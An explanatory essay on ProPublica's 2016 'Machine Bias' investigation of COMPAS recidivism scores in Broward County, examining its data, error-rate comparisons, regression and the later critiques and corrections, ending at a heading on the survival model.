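# ProPublica's "Machine Bias": the 2016 investigation of COMPAS risk scores in Broward County

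## What the article reported and how Broward County used COMPAS

On May 23, 2016, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner. *Machine Bias* investigated COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial set of scores that courts, jails and probation offices in the United States used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. The reporters took the scores that Broward County, Florida, had given to over 7,000 arrested people during 2013 and 2014, and looked up who faced new charges within two years. They used this to check how often the scores were right, and whether they were wrong in the same way for black and white defendants. They concluded that the errors differed by race, and the line under the headline called the software "biased against blacks".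 Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis in a letter that the reporters quoted.

Eric Holder, then U.S. Attorney General, raised the question of bias in risk scores in a 2014 speech to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. He credited the scores with helping parole boards and thought they could match released prisoners with the right services. But he worried about their use in sentencing, saying that sentences that depended on a defendant's education, socioeconomic background or neighborhood might worsen disparities that were "already far too common". (In his prepared text, the tools "may inadvertently undermine" equal justice. ProPublica's quotation omits "may", though Holder could have dropped it himself when speaking.) He said that the Justice Department was urging the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, to study the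 matter. The commission did not launch a study. It told the reporters that it was not currently analyzing bias in risk assessments, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's technical companion to the article.

The reporters had little academic research to draw on. In 2013, Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk tools and found that most had been validated in only one or two studies, often by the tool's own developers. On racial bias, Desmarais told ProPublica, "The data do not exist." Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp did publish a large study in 2016, but it examined a different tool, used for federal offenders. They found that black offenders had higher average scores and concluded that bias did not explain the difference.

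### The score and its inputs

Tim Brennan and Dave Wells founded Northpointe in 1989. Brennan was then a statistics professor at the University of Colorado, and Wells ran a corrections program in Traverse City, Michigan. They wanted to improve on the Level of Service Inventory, a leading Canadian risk score, with a tool that covered the major theories of why people commit crimes. COMPAS dates from 1998, according to the company's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). They sold Northpointe to the Toronto conglomerate Constellation Software in 2011, and Northpointe later took the name equivant.

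COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The software computes a raw score and ranks it against the raw scores of a norm group, a reference sample of offenders divided into ten roughly equal parts. Someone with a 4 has a higher raw score than about 30 percent of the norm group and a lower one than about 60 percent. An 8 therefore does not mean an 80 percent chance of a new arrest, and the same raw score can lead to a different COMPAS score if an agency picks a different norm group.

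The full questionnaire has 137 items, with some answers taken from criminal records and the rest from the defendant. Angwin and colleagues quoted several items, including whether a parent had ever gone to jail and whether "a hungry person has a right to steal". They described COMPAS as a set of scores derived from 137 questions, which is fair to the whole product but misleading about the two scores they tested. Most of the items are used for "needs" scales, such as social isolation or criminal thinking, which help a probation officer choose a treatment program. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a later study, the company said the risk assessment used "six inputs only" but did not list them.

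The manual is more forthcoming about the violent score, which has five components:

raw violent score = − w₁ × (current age) − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (vocational and educational problems) + w₅ × (history of noncompliance)

Each w is a weight that Northpointe estimated from past cases and does not publish. The minus signs mean that the score falls as a person gets older and is lower for someone first arrested at an older age. The last three components are themselves small scales, each combining several questionnaire items, so the five components draw on 28 items in all.

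According to the manual, the general score uses 25 items, and its main factors are criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), which draws on the company's documentation, gives a somewhat different list: criminal involvement, substance abuse, vocational and educational problems, and the two ages. An outsider cannot tell which list is right for a given county. On the Sunday before publication, Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of the formula, including that education and employment count, but did not disclose the calculations.

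Race is not an input, and the questionnaire does not ask about it, but the scores could still differ by race. Brennan told the reporters that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness: "If those are omitted from your risk assessment, accuracy goes down."

### Broward County's jail, and a sentence in Wisconsin

Broward County used COMPAS to help pick out people who could await trial outside jail, not for sentencing, the use that had worried Holder. The county's crowded jail system was under a court-appointed monitor because of a lawsuit that inmates brought in the 1970s. In 2008 the sheriff's office decided against building another jail and adopted COMPAS. David Scharf, who ran the office's community programs, put the cost at about $22,000 a year and told the reporters that the risk factors had no bearing on a sentence.

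The best description of how the county used COMPAS is in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), which Florida State University researchers wrote for the sheriff two years after the adoption. Pretrial staff interviewed people in the main jail before their first court appearance and spent about twenty minutes on each, including record checks. They used only the scales for criminal history, violence, noncompliance, housing, substance abuse, education and work. If the county still worked this way in 2013, staff probably never asked pretrial defendants the question about the hungry person. The software then produced three scores, for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. ProPublica analyzed the first two.

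Angwin and colleagues wrote that the county had scored nearly everyone arrested since 2008, except people facing murder and other capital charges, but the early numbers do not fit that claim. Blomberg and colleagues counted 94,253 jail bookings from January 2009 to late June 2010, and 9,408 pretrial assessments in 2009. Adjusted for the different periods, that is roughly one booking in seven. Staff could cover the main jail but not the three satellite booking sites, and they skipped people who refused an interview or were likely to post a low bond quickly. Coverage may have grown by 2013, but anyone who repeats the investigation should still treat the people with scores as a selected group, not as everyone arrested.

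The scores also affected how closely the county supervised people after release. Under its 2010 protocol, a combined score of 1 to 5 meant a weekly phone call and a visit every other month. A score of 6 or 7 meant several contacts a week, and staff recommended electronic monitoring for scores of 8 or higher. ProPublica counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The county's scores and ProPublica's are not strictly comparable, because the county combined three scores into one, but a 5 in Broward did not necessarily bring extra supervision.

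It is unclear how much the scores influenced pretrial release. Judge John Hurley, who ran most of the pretrial release hearings, began receiving them in March 2009, and Blomberg and colleagues found it difficult to determine how far he relied on them. In 2016 Hurley told ProPublica that the scores had helped when he was new to the job, but that "I haven't relied on COMPAS in a couple years." He looked instead at the prior record, the type of crime, ties to the community and past failures to appear. That suggests he stopped relying on the scores around 2014, so he may have used them for only part of the period that ProPublica studied. The reporters found a slight correlation between higher scores and longer pretrial detention, but cautioned that people with high scores may also be poorer and less able to pay a bond.

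For a case where a score clearly mattered, the reporters went to Wisconsin, where judges saw COMPAS results at sentencing. Paul Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail with supervision afterwards, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to the deal. At the hearing in February 2013, Judge James Babler looked at Zilly's scores, high for violence and medium for general recidivism, and called the assessment "about as bad as it could be". He threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three of supervision. On appeal the defense called Brennan, who testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing and did not like the idea of it as the sole evidence for a decision. Babler cut the term to 18 months, and said that this was probably what he would have given without COMPAS. By the judge's own account, then, the score had added six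 months. (Eric Loomis, another Wisconsin defendant, was challenging the use of a score in his sentence when the article came out.)

Zilly's case is good evidence that a score can lengthen a sentence. It doesn't directly tell us about error rates in Broward, and those rates may not apply to people awaiting sentencing in Wisconsin.

### The findings and the paired cases

In what follows, recidivism means a new arrest or charge within two years of the score. That is not the same as a new crime, since many crimes lead to no arrest and some arrests are mistaken. The main results were these:

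- Of the people whom COMPAS marked as higher risk for violent crime, 20 percent went on to face a violent charge.
- Of the people marked as higher risk for any crime, 61 percent had a new arrest.
- Among people with no new arrest, 44.9 percent of black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had carried the higher-risk label.
- Among people with a new arrest, 47.7 percent of white defendants and 28.0 percent of black defendants had carried the low-risk label.
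- After a statistical adjustment for criminal history, later recidivism, age and gender, black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score for any crime, and 77 percent more likely for violent crime.

"Machine Bias" compares the risk scores of individual defendants. In the spring of 2014, Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, and a friend picked up an unlocked child's bicycle and a scooter in a Fort Lauderdale suburb, then dropped them when a woman ran after them. A neighbor had already called the police, and they were charged with burglary and petty theft for the items, which were worth a total of $80. The summer before, Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools from a Home Depot. Borden had a record of four juvenile misdemeanors, while Prater's record included two armed robberies and an attempted one, and he had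 served five years in prison. Borden received a score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics. The article also has a photograph of Bernard Parker, who was rated high risk, beside Dylan Fugett, who was rated low risk. It also describes James Rivelli, a shoplifter with a long record who received a 3 and soon faced felony charges again.

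The cases show that the software could produce scores that look absurd next to a person's criminal record. They also show the consequences an arrest could have. Hurley raised the bond for Borden and her friend, Sade Jones, from the recommended $0 to $1,000 each, and they spent two nights in jail. Even in this case, it is hard to tell what role the scores played, because Borden's was high and Jones's was medium but they got the same bond, and Hurley did not remember the case.

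The pairs cannot show that race caused the difference in scores. Borden and Prater also differed in age by 23 years, and Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS depends heavily on age. In a hypothetical example in Northpointe's manual, a 51-year-old man with several arrests for violence, the first at 33, gets a 3 on the violent scale. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would get an 8. This scale is different from the one for general recidivism, but the example shows how an older robber can score below a young bicycle thief without race playing a part. Incorrect data could also explain the difference. Rudin and colleagues found many Broward defendants with long records and low scores, but could not tell whether these were errors because the formula is secret. Rivelli guessed that his five years in a Massachusetts prison had not counted toward his score.

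A pair of cases also cannot show how common such mistakes are; a fair test has to count all the defendants. The reporters chose these people after they knew the outcomes, and they could have drawn pairs that point the other way from the same data. ProPublica's tables include 349 white defendants with a higher-risk label and no new arrest, and 532 black defendants with a low-risk label who did have one. Northpointe similarly argues in its manual that the scales identify groups with higher rates of rearrest, so one wrong prediction about one person does not show that the scales have failed.

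### Four ways to count

Take an invented group of 100 defendants. Over two years 40 of them have a new arrest and 60 do not. The score had flagged 45 of the 100 as higher risk, and 27 of those 45 are among the people with a new arrest. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| Low risk | 13 | 42 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

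The **base rate** is the share of the whole group, regardless of score, that had a new arrest. Here it is 40/100, or 40 percent.

The **false positive rate** is the share of people with no new arrest who had the higher-risk label, which here is 18/60, or 30 percent.

The **false negative rate** is the share of people with a new arrest who had the low-risk label. Here it is 13/40, or 32.5 percent.

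The **positive predictive value** is the share of people marked higher risk who were arrested again, which is 27 of 45, or 60 percent.

The same 18 people are 30 percent of those with no new arrest and 40 percent of those with the higher-risk label, and the two figures are easy to confuse. ProPublica's two racial gaps are gaps in the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The article's table lists the false positive rate under the heading "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend" and gives it as 44.9 percent for black defendants. This means that 44.9 percent of the black defendants with no new arrest had the higher-risk label. A reader could mistake it for the percentage of black defendants with that label who had no new arrest.

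The 61 and 20 percent figures are positive predictive values, which should be compared with the base rate. Angwin and colleagues called the general score "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", apparently because they compared 61 percent with 50. But flagging half of the invented group by coin flip would flag about 20 of the 40 people with a new arrest and 30 of the other 60, for a positive predictive value of 40 percent, the same as the base rate. In ProPublica's Broward tables, the base rate was about 45 percent for any new offense and 11 percent for a violent one, so 61 and 20 percent are both real improvements on chance, although four out of five people labeled higher risk for violence had no new violent charge within two years.

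## How the reporters gathered records and built the sample

The reporters needed COMPAS scores and jail records from the Broward sheriff, court records from the county clerk, and records of prison terms from the Florida Department of Corrections.

ProPublica chose COMPAS because it was one of the most popular scores in the country. It chose Broward because the county was large and used the scores for pretrial release, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The reporters relied heavily on those laws, as mathbabe noted in *ProPublica report recidivism risk models are racist* (2016), a blog post from the day after ProPublica's story was published. But there is no particular reason to think a county chosen partly for its records is typical of the United States, and Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) class the Broward data as a convenience sample in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*.

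### Matching scores to court cases

The sheriff's office gave ProPublica scores for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, in response to a public records request. ProPublica discarded assessments from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial.

The reporters then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the clerk's website, covering the period up to April 1, 2016. They matched records to scores by first name, last name and date of birth, as the Florida State researchers had done in their 2010 study for the sheriff. They also used jail and prison records to see how long each person had been locked up, since people in custody have little opportunity to be arrested again. On average, the defendants spent about 623 days out of custody.

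Matching records by name and birth date is prone to error, because a clerk's typo can break a true match or create a false one. The reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 15, or 3.75 percent, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, about 440 of the 11,757 people would have the wrong criminal record attached. That is probably too few to explain the gap in false positive rates between black defendants (45 percent) and white defendants (23 percent). But ProPublica gave only one overall error rate, so readers can't tell whether mismatches were more common for one group.

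ProPublica used the sheriff's race categories, which were black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American, with 343 cases marked "Other". It is unclear whether defendants reported their own race or an officer decided it, according to Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, a standardized description of the data. Bao, Zhou and colleagues object in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that these categories treat Hispanic as a race, when it is usually an ethnicity. A Hispanic defendant who is also black or white is therefore counted in neither of those groups. Because the groups depend on how the sheriff's office recorded race, someone repeating the work in another county may get different ones.

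### What counted as recidivism

ProPublica based its definition of recidivism on one that Northpointe used in a 2009 validation study, which counted "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing" for any offense in the uniform crime reporting codes. The reporters interpreted this as a criminal offense that led to a jail booking and took place after the crime for which the person had been scored.

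It was not always clear which crime had led to a person's COMPAS assessment. The reporters looked for a case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment and treated it as the one behind the score. If they found none, they removed the person from the analysis.

Angwin and colleagues did not count traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, or arrests for missing a court date as recidivism. They also left out later charges for crimes that predated the assessment, since those don't show what a person did after being scored. They did count misdemeanors, such as driving with an expired license. For violent recidivism they used the FBI's definition, which covers murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

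ProPublica took the two-year window from Northpointe's manual, which said the score predicted a new misdemeanor or felony within two years of the assessment. ProPublica also cited a U.S. Sentencing Commission study of 25,000 federal prisoners, in which most of those who reoffended did so within two years of release. The window seems right for testing the company's claim, but it fits Broward's pretrial use of the scores less well because, as Bao and colleagues point out, it includes arrests after the original case had closed.

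A bigger problem is that an arrest is only a stand-in for a crime. Suppose that two groups have 100 people each, and that 50 people in each group commit a new crime. In both groups the score flags 60 percent of the offenders and 30 percent of everyone else. Police catch 40 of the offenders in group A and 30 in group B, regardless of their scores. The measured results would be:

| | Group A (40 caught) | Group B (30 caught) |
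|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 24/45 = 53% | 18/45 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 21/60 = 35% | 27/70 = 39% |

The two groups behaved identically and were scored identically, but every measured rate differs. The score looks more accurate in group A only because police made more arrests there. The false positive rate is higher in group B because offenders who were flagged but never caught count as false positives.

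If police were more likely to catch black offenders after the assessment, that alone would tend to shrink the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. But past arrests also affect the scores. Heavier policing in earlier years could raise the scores of black defendants who then commit no new crime, which would widen the gap. Bao and colleagues argue that arrest data carry both kinds of bias and that correcting for them is hard because nobody has a record of the crimes themselves.

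The reporters also missed some arrests. Criminal Justice Datasheets warns that the clerk's database holds only local charges, so a defendant arrested in a neighboring county could count as having no new arrest.

### Which figures rest on which sample

ProPublica used different samples for different calculations. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein, a Federal Trade Commission economist working independently of the agency, traces how the sample shrank. It lost 719 of its 11,757 people because the reporters could not find usable case information for them. The last 756 ID numbers are also missing from the later files, for no stated reason, although many of those people had been scored early enough to include. The two groups overlap, and removing both leaves 10,331 people.

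The later samples depend on what each method needs:

| People | Who is included | Results that rest on them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,314 | Defendants with any length of follow-up | The survival analysis, which compares new arrests over time at each risk level |
| 7,214 | Defendants with two years of follow-up, as ProPublica applied that rule | The 61 percent positive predictive value, and the false positive and false negative rates for any crime |
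| 6,172 | A smaller two-year sample with details of the original case | The finding that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher-risk score |
| 6,454 | The two-year sample for violent crime | The 20 percent positive predictive value |
| 4,020 | A smaller two-year sample for violent crime | The 77 percent figure for violent-risk scores |

The article's "more than 7,000 people" refers to the group of 7,214. The technical companion's "more than 10,000" refers to the group of 10,314, which is 17 fewer than Barenstein counted.

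Northpointe complained that the different samples gave different results, and that the scores looked most accurate among people with complete case records. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters agreed that the results differed but defended using different samples. A survival analysis takes time into account, so it can include someone with only 18 months of records, while a count of who had a new arrest within two years cannot. The reporters also conceded that four of the 10,985 people in the survival analysis for violent crime mistakenly had overlapping time intervals, but said that removing them would not change the results.

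That defense seems right for the general scores, but the violent samples are messier. Barenstein found that the smaller violent-crime file ProPublica released, with 4,743 people, leaves out anyone whose new offense was nonviolent, even though they should count as having no new violent offense. Leaving them out would inflate the rate of violent recidivism. The published rates fit that explanation, at 16 percent in the sample of 4,020 people and 11 percent in the sample of 6,454.

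### Were pretrial defendants the right people to test?

In September 2016, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a rejoinder to the investigation, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They first objected that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on the wrong population. Northpointe had built the two recidivism scales for people under supervision after their cases were decided, such as probationers. ProPublica had excluded those people, without what the researchers considered an acceptable reason, and kept defendants who had not yet been convicted. They argued that a pretrial tool is supposed to predict different things, such as whether someone will miss a court date, and that ProPublica had excluded arrests for missing court dates.

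When Northpointe asked a similar question, ProPublica replied that it had limited the analysis to pretrial scores "because that is the primary use of the score in Broward County." Flores and colleagues acknowledged that the county gave both recidivism scales to pretrial defendants.

ProPublica has the better argument about whether Broward's scores made different errors for black and white defendants, because it studied the people the county was scoring. A tool can still do harm outside its intended use, and the objection looks more like a criticism of the county than of the reporters. But the results don't show how COMPAS performs for probationers, the population it was built for. ProPublica had scores for another 6,853 people from other stages of the system, and running the same test on them could have shown whether the pattern held there.

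### The 998 extra recidivists

The most serious known mistake in the data went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein found it by plotting the 7,214 people by the date of their COMPAS assessment. The court records ended on April 1, 2016, so the sample should have excluded anyone assessed after April 1, 2014, because they could not have two full years of follow-up. But it included people assessed after that date, through the end of 2014, all of whom were recidivists.

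The cause was ProPublica's rule for who stayed in the file, which kept people who had either two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years. For example, someone assessed in September 2014 and arrested again that December would stay in, but someone assessed at the same time with no new arrest by April 2016 would be dropped because two years had not passed. The rule added 998 recidivists without the matching people who had not been arrested again.

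Barenstein removed everyone assessed after April 1, 2014 and recalculated:

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| People with a new arrest | 3,251 | 2,253 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Positive predictive value, everyone | 61% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value, black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| Positive predictive value, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
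| False positive rate, black defendants | 45% | 45% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23% | 23% |

The correction cannot change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and it removes none of them. The overall false negative rate barely changed, going from 37.4 to 37.3 percent, because 62 percent of the extra recidivists carried the higher-risk label, compared with 63 percent of the other recidivists.

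ProPublica's main finding about race therefore holds after the correction, but its figures for how often COMPAS was right were inaccurate. The corrected positive predictive value of 52 percent is still about 16 percentage points above the corrected base rate.

Northpointe and the Flores team both used ProPublica's files to criticize its analysis, and neither noticed the mistake. The Flores rejoinder gives a base rate of 47 percent, which is far too high for the same reason. The error arguably hurt Northpointe's case more than ProPublica's, since the company's defense relied on predictive values.

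### The published files

Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its work. Its repository, *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, contains the code and a database of criminal histories, jail and prison time, demographics and scores. Flores and colleagues thanked the reporters for sharing the data, in a paper that was otherwise mostly critical of them. Rudin and colleagues built their own files from the database. Other researchers studied questions that the reporters had not pursued. Hamilton's *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), for example, examined how the scores treated Hispanic defendants. By mid-2021 the data had become a standard test set, and Fabris and colleagues found it in 81 of the 558 fairness papers they surveyed. The release also exposed the defendants, who are named in the files and never gave consent.

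ProPublica does not appear to have corrected the data. In March 2026 its technical companion still showed the original tables with no correction note. In April 2024 the repository's introduction did not mention the error, and Criminal Justice Datasheets describes the dataset as unmaintained, with no updates since 2017. Students who follow Downey's case study in *Predicting Crime* load the same 7,214 rows.

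Barenstein's revised analysis is in a separate GitHub repository, under the name mbarenstein, but the basic repair is one line of code that drops everyone assessed after April 1, 2014. Anyone who reuses the files should also recalculate age, because ProPublica measured it in April 2016 instead of on the day of the assessment, which makes the defendants roughly one to three years too old.

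## How the reporters measured racial disparity

ProPublica began by counting how many defendants of each race got each score. White defendants' scores were concentrated at the low end, while black defendants' scores were spread fairly evenly from 1 to 10. *Demo*, a recalculation included with the Python fairness library Responsibly, gives the counts for the sample of 6,172 people. Of the 2,103 white defendants, 605 got a 1 and 50 got a 10. Of the 3,175 black defendants, 365 got a 1 and 227 got a 10. Fifty-eight percent of black defendants and 33 percent of white defendants scored 5 or more.

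That difference in scores alone doesn't show bias, because 52 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants in this sample had a new arrest. ProPublica had said as much about the raw distributions, and went on to compare the scores with later arrests. Flores and colleagues still accused the reporters of confusing a difference in average scores with bias.

### The error tables

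The reporters borrowed their main method from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army. He had tested a different risk tool on 532 men in a work-release program, and found that it wrongly rated 42.7 percent of African Americans and 27.7 percent of whites as high risk. ProPublica made the same kind of table for COMPAS, using the sample of 7,214:

| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
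| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The false positive rate was 44.85 percent for black defendants (805 of 1,795), which the article rounded to 44.9, and 23.5 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was 28.0 percent for black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 47.7 percent for white defendants (461 of 966).

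The article's 61 percent is the positive predictive value for all races together, or 2,035/3,317. ProPublica's technical companion describes this as how often the score "correctly predicted an offender's recidivism", which is easy to read as overall accuracy. Accuracy also has to count the 2,681 people with a low-risk label and no new arrest. It comes to (2,035 + 2,681)/7,214, or about 65 percent. Calling everyone low risk would have been right 55 percent of the time. (These are ProPublica's original counts, before Barenstein's correction.)

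The score's predictions were correct for 64 percent of black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants. So the article was fair to say that the score made mistakes at roughly the same rate for both groups, but in different ways.

Accuracy is nearly useless for judging the violent crime score. The score was right about 70 percent of the time, but calling everyone low risk would have been right 89 percent of the time, because only 11 percent of defendants had a new violent charge. Comparing the groups that the score separated is more informative. About 20 percent of the people labeled higher risk had a new violent charge, against 8 percent of those labeled low risk. The racial gap in errors was about as wide as for general recidivism. The false positive rate was 38 percent for black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, and the false negative rate was 38 percent for black defendants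 and 63 percent for white defendants.

ProPublica later misread one of its own statistics. For each group, it had divided the share of rearrested defendants who were labeled higher risk by the share of other defendants who were given that label. The result, called a likelihood ratio, was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica said this meant that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. Its tables show the opposite, with 63 percent of higher-scored black defendants rearrested, compared with 59 percent of higher-scored white defendants. The likelihood ratio measures how much the label changes the odds of a new arrest, and black defendants had higher odds to begin with, so their odds remained higher despite the smaller ratio.

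### Moving the cut-off

All of these rates depend on counting a score of 5 as higher risk. Northpointe objected that combining the medium and high groups inflated the false positive rate. Flores and colleagues added that COMPAS was designed to estimate probabilities for three risk groups, not to sort people into future offenders and everyone else. They wrote that researchers who reduce three groups to two should follow the standard practice of running the analysis both ways, once with medium joined to high and once with medium joined to low.

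ProPublica based its cut-off on Northpointe's manual, which says that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies than low scores". It also tried a higher cut-off, counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, and found a false positive rate of 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants.

Flores and colleagues ran both versions on a slightly different sample, the 5,278 black and white defendants with details of their original case:

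| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, scores 5 to 10 | 42% | 22% |
| False positive rate, scores 8 to 10 | 14% | 5% |
| False negative rate, scores 5 to 10 | 28% | 50% |
| False negative rate, scores 8 to 10 | 62% | 80% |

Northpointe was right that the lower cut-off produces more false positives, but it does not cause the racial disparity, which appears at both cut-offs in both analyses. In ProPublica's figures, the disparity at the higher cut-off is smaller as a difference (11 percentage points instead of 21) but larger as a ratio (about three to one instead of about two to one). Flores and colleagues wrote that the recommended practice gave "a somewhat different pattern of results". The error rates did differ, but each kind of error was still more common in the same group.

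### Where "45 percent more likely" comes from

The error tables do not adjust for age or criminal record. To do that, ProPublica used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no result. The result here was a score of 5 or more. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.25.) Leaving out the terms for other racial groups, the fitted model was:

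ln(odds of a higher-risk score) = −1.526 + 0.477 × (black) + 0.221 × (female) + 1.308 × (under 25) − 1.356 × (over 45) + 0.269 × (number of prior offenses) − 0.311 × (misdemeanor charge) + 0.686 × (new arrest within two years)

Each term in parentheses, except the number of prior offenses, is 1 if it applies to the person and 0 if it does not.

If the variables are all 0, the person is a white man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offenses and no new arrest. His odds of a higher-risk score are e^−1.526 = 0.217, which is a probability of 0.217/1.217, or 17.9 percent. For a black man with the same profile, the sum is −1.526 + 0.477 = −1.049, so his odds are 0.350 and his probability is 25.9 percent. Dividing 25.9 by 17.9 gives 1.45, which is where "45 percent more likely" comes from. D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a tutorial that reruns ProPublica's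 code, gets the same answer with a formula that converts odds ratios into relative risks.

The odds ratio is e^0.477 = 1.61, and the model applies it to everyone. The 45 percent is true only of that one profile. It changes when the starting probability changes:

| Man charged with a felony | White | Black | Black defendant more likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 45, no priors, no new arrest | 17.9% | 25.9% | 45% |
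| Over 45, no priors, no new arrest | 5.3% | 8.3% | 56% |
| Under 25, two priors, new arrest | 73.2% | 81.5% | 11% |

The 45 percent figure applies to a reference profile that is not typical, though ProPublica's wording suggests that it applies to black defendants in general. In the whole sample, 33 percent of white defendants had a higher-risk score, and from that starting point an odds ratio of 1.61 would make a black defendant about 34 percent more likely to get one. The 77 percent figure for violent crime has the same limitation, since it compares probabilities of 9.6 and 17.0 percent for the reference profile. Reporting the odds ratios, or an average over the actual defendants, would have been safer.

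### Predicting the score or predicting the arrest

Flores and colleagues thought the regression was backwards because it used a new arrest to predict the score, which comes before the arrest. They suspected that the reporters had confused their independent and dependent variables. Their own regressions predicted a new arrest.

With only age, sex and race in the model, black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of a new arrest of white defendants. The resemblance to ProPublica's 45 percent is a coincidence. Adding the COMPAS score reduced the ratio to 1.09, which was no longer statistically significant. Each extra point on the score raised the odds of a new arrest by about 30 percent, and this increase did not differ significantly by race. For violent crime, the ratio fell from 1.57 to 1.24, and the remaining difference was also not significant. The researchers concluded that a given score meant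 roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest for black and white defendants, which is the usual test for bias in educational and psychological testing.

ProPublica replied that it used the model to test whether black defendants got higher scores than white defendants who were similar in other ways, and that the model "wasn't trying to predict who would recidivate". Including later arrests made the comparison stricter, because the defendants being compared were also alike in whether they were arrested again.

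I think both regressions are legitimate and their results are compatible. Suppose that unemployment raises the risk of a new arrest, that the score counts it, and that black defendants are more often unemployed than white defendants. If a black man and a white man have the same age and record but only the black man is out of work, he gets a higher score. ProPublica's regression has no data on employment, so it attributes the difference to race. The Flores regression finds no effect of race, because his higher score matches his higher risk.

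The coefficient of 0.477 shows that the factors in ProPublica's files do not explain the whole difference in scores. It doesn't show that the formula penalizes race itself. But the Flores result doesn't address the objection that unemployment shouldn't count toward the score.

### The objection about age

Rudin and colleagues argue that the regression fails because it handles age incorrectly. They plotted raw COMPAS scores against age and looked at the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. Those scores formed a curve, not the straight line that the formula in Northpointe's manual would produce. They estimate that the general score falls by 0.056 raw points a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The violent score falls faster among the youngest defendants, by 0.205 a year until about 22.

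The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If a regression does not adjust fully for age, some of the effect of being young will show up as an effect of being black.

An early version of the paper said that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age, but the published model used three age bands. The final version says more cautiously that ProPublica "assumed a specific form for age". The objection still partly holds because the bands are wide. On the estimated curve, a 26-year-old gets about 0.74 more raw points than a 44-year-old, but ProPublica's model treats them as the same age. It puts an 18-year-old and a 26-year-old in separate bands, though they differ by only about 0.45 points.

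Northpointe responded that the equation in its manual was an informal description, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the manual's scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker took this as a sign that they had been right about the curve. "Is this truly an informal description?" they wrote. "It is an equation!" They also acknowledged that they could find flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because the reporters had published their data and code.

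Their evidence that race matters little is weaker than their evidence about age. They subtracted the age curve from the raw scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the typical error slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506 in their best model. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But the error fell in all four types of model they tried, and a factor can add little to overall accuracy and still shift one group's scores. When they reran a regression like ProPublica's on their own version of the data, the race coefficient stayed large and significant. A more direct test would be to add the age curve to that regression and see how far the race coefficient falls.

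Rudin and colleagues also applied the error-rate test to a rule that uses only age and predicts a new arrest for anyone 24 or younger. The rule's false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. Both gaps are roughly half the size of those ProPublica found for COMPAS. A reader who thinks it is fair to use age therefore can't treat the whole gap as evidence of unfairness. Rudin and colleagues suggest criminal history as an explanation for the other half, since black defendants in the data tend to have longer records.

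### The survival model

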